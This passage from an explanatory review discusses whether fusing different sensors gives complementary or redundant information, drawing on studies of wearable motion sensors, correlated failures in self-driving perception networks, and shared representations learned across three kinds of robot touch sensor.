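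Xu, Anand and colleagues (2026) found more consistent benefits from fusion in *Inertia-1*, a large study of wearable motion sensors. They trained a network on wrist acceleration without labels, then adapted copies of it to other sensors and body positions. They combined signals by joining the copies' features and training a classifier on them. Adding sensors, such as gyroscopes and magnetometers, consistently raised performance, and so did adding body positions.

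Xu and colleagues conclude that the signals provide complementary information rather than redundant copies. The calculation above shows that this doesn't follow from better performance alone, since two noisy measurements of the same thing would also help. Their comparison of the combined features adds some useful detail. They measured neighbor purity, the share of a recording's nearest neighbors that have the same activity label:

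| Features | Neighbor purity |
|---|---|
| One sensor in one position | 0.667 |
| All sensors | 0.664 |
| All body positions | 0.809 |
| One sensor plus random numbers | 0.516 |

Adding body positions made the activities much easier to separate, but adding kinds of sensor made almost no difference by this measure, even though it improved classification. The extra sensors' features grouped the activities little better than the original sensor's did, but they weren't just noise, because adding random numbers lowered the purity a lot. Positions may have helped more because an ankle can move while the wrist stays still, whereas an accelerometer and a gyroscope on the same wrist record the same movement. The comparison is rough, because Xu and colleagues averaged these figures over several datasets with different sensors and positions.

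### Do the networks fail on the same cases?

A more direct test would count how often two sensors' networks fail on the same recordings. This matters for self-driving cars, where a camera, a lidar and a radar are each supposed to detect what the others miss. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. If one detector instead misses 10% of the pedestrians that the other misses, both miss the same pedestrian one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often, even though each detector's own accuracy is unchanged.

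*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) examined correlations between networks' errors. In one test, networks received views of the same three-dimensional handwritten digits from different directions. The paper concludes that engineers can't assume independent errors, even when the networks have different sources of data. However, a camera image and a radar signal differ much more than two views of a digit, and the paper notes that its findings don't directly apply to such different sensors.

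Different sensors could still fail together. A distant pedestrian behind a parked car is hard for any sensor to detect. A wrong label in the test data also makes every correct network appear to fail on the same case. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes faults that can undermine the usual assumption that sensors fail independently, such as software that freezes or delays data before fusion. In contrast, direct sunlight can blind a camera while the radar continues to measure distances.

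Redundancy can also change with the conditions. *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that there is less need to keep heavily overlapping camera and lidar data when the weather is clear. A second sensor might therefore add almost nothing to average accuracy and still be essential in fog. To measure this, researchers should report how often the networks fail together under each condition, alongside the rate expected if their errors were independent. They could make this comparison for each mode of transport using only the phone networks' outputs.

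### Touch sensors trained to agree

*TACTX* (Park, Bhadang and colleagues, 2026) used three robot touch sensors that work in physically different ways. One films a soft surface as it deforms, another measures changes in a magnetic field, and the third measures pressure through changes in electrical resistance. The researchers mounted two sensors at a time on opposite fingers of a gripper and recorded 2,670 grasps of ten simple objects.

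A separate network for each sensor learned to compress its signal into 16 numbers. Training rewarded the networks for producing similar numbers for the same grasp and for preserving enough information to reconstruct both sensors' signals. The resulting representations were largely shared across sensors. A linear probe identified the source sensor 47.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance and 67.5% when the networks trained only on reconstruction. Classifiers trained to identify objects from one sensor's numbers were right 60.8% of the time on that sensor and 56.2% on the others, so most of the object information they could use carried over between sensors.

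Park and colleagues also trained robot control programs with one touch sensor and ran them with another, without retraining. The robot succeeded in 45.9% of trials, compared with 27.5% when it used only cameras.

Transfer worked better in some directions than others. Programs succeeded in 49% of trials when moved from the pressure sensor to the magnetic one, but in only 23% when moved the other way. Park and colleagues suggest that a program trained on the magnetic sensor's 15 numbers may never learn to use the finer detail in the pressure sensor's 192. However, programs that used only cameras also did much worse when moved from the magnetic sensor to the pressure sensor, succeeding in 8% of trials compared with 26% the other way. These programs received no touch data, so much of the difference must have another cause, such as how well each sensor's surface grips objects.

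The common representation may also have left out information unique to one sensor. When the robot used the same sensor throughout, the original touch signals worked better than the 16 numbers for inserting plugs (73% against 60%) and wiping boards (83% against 73%). The original signals worked slightly worse for turning objects and for the standard pick-and-place task.

These results show that the three signals share useful information about contact, but they don't show how similar separately trained networks would be. The study has no separately trained networks to compare, because even the networks trained only on reconstruction had to reconstruct one another's signals. To measure that similarity, researchers could train each network to reconstruct only its own signal, fit a rotation between the networks' representations using some of the grasps, and test it on the rest, much as Apple's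 researchers did for pulse and acceleration.
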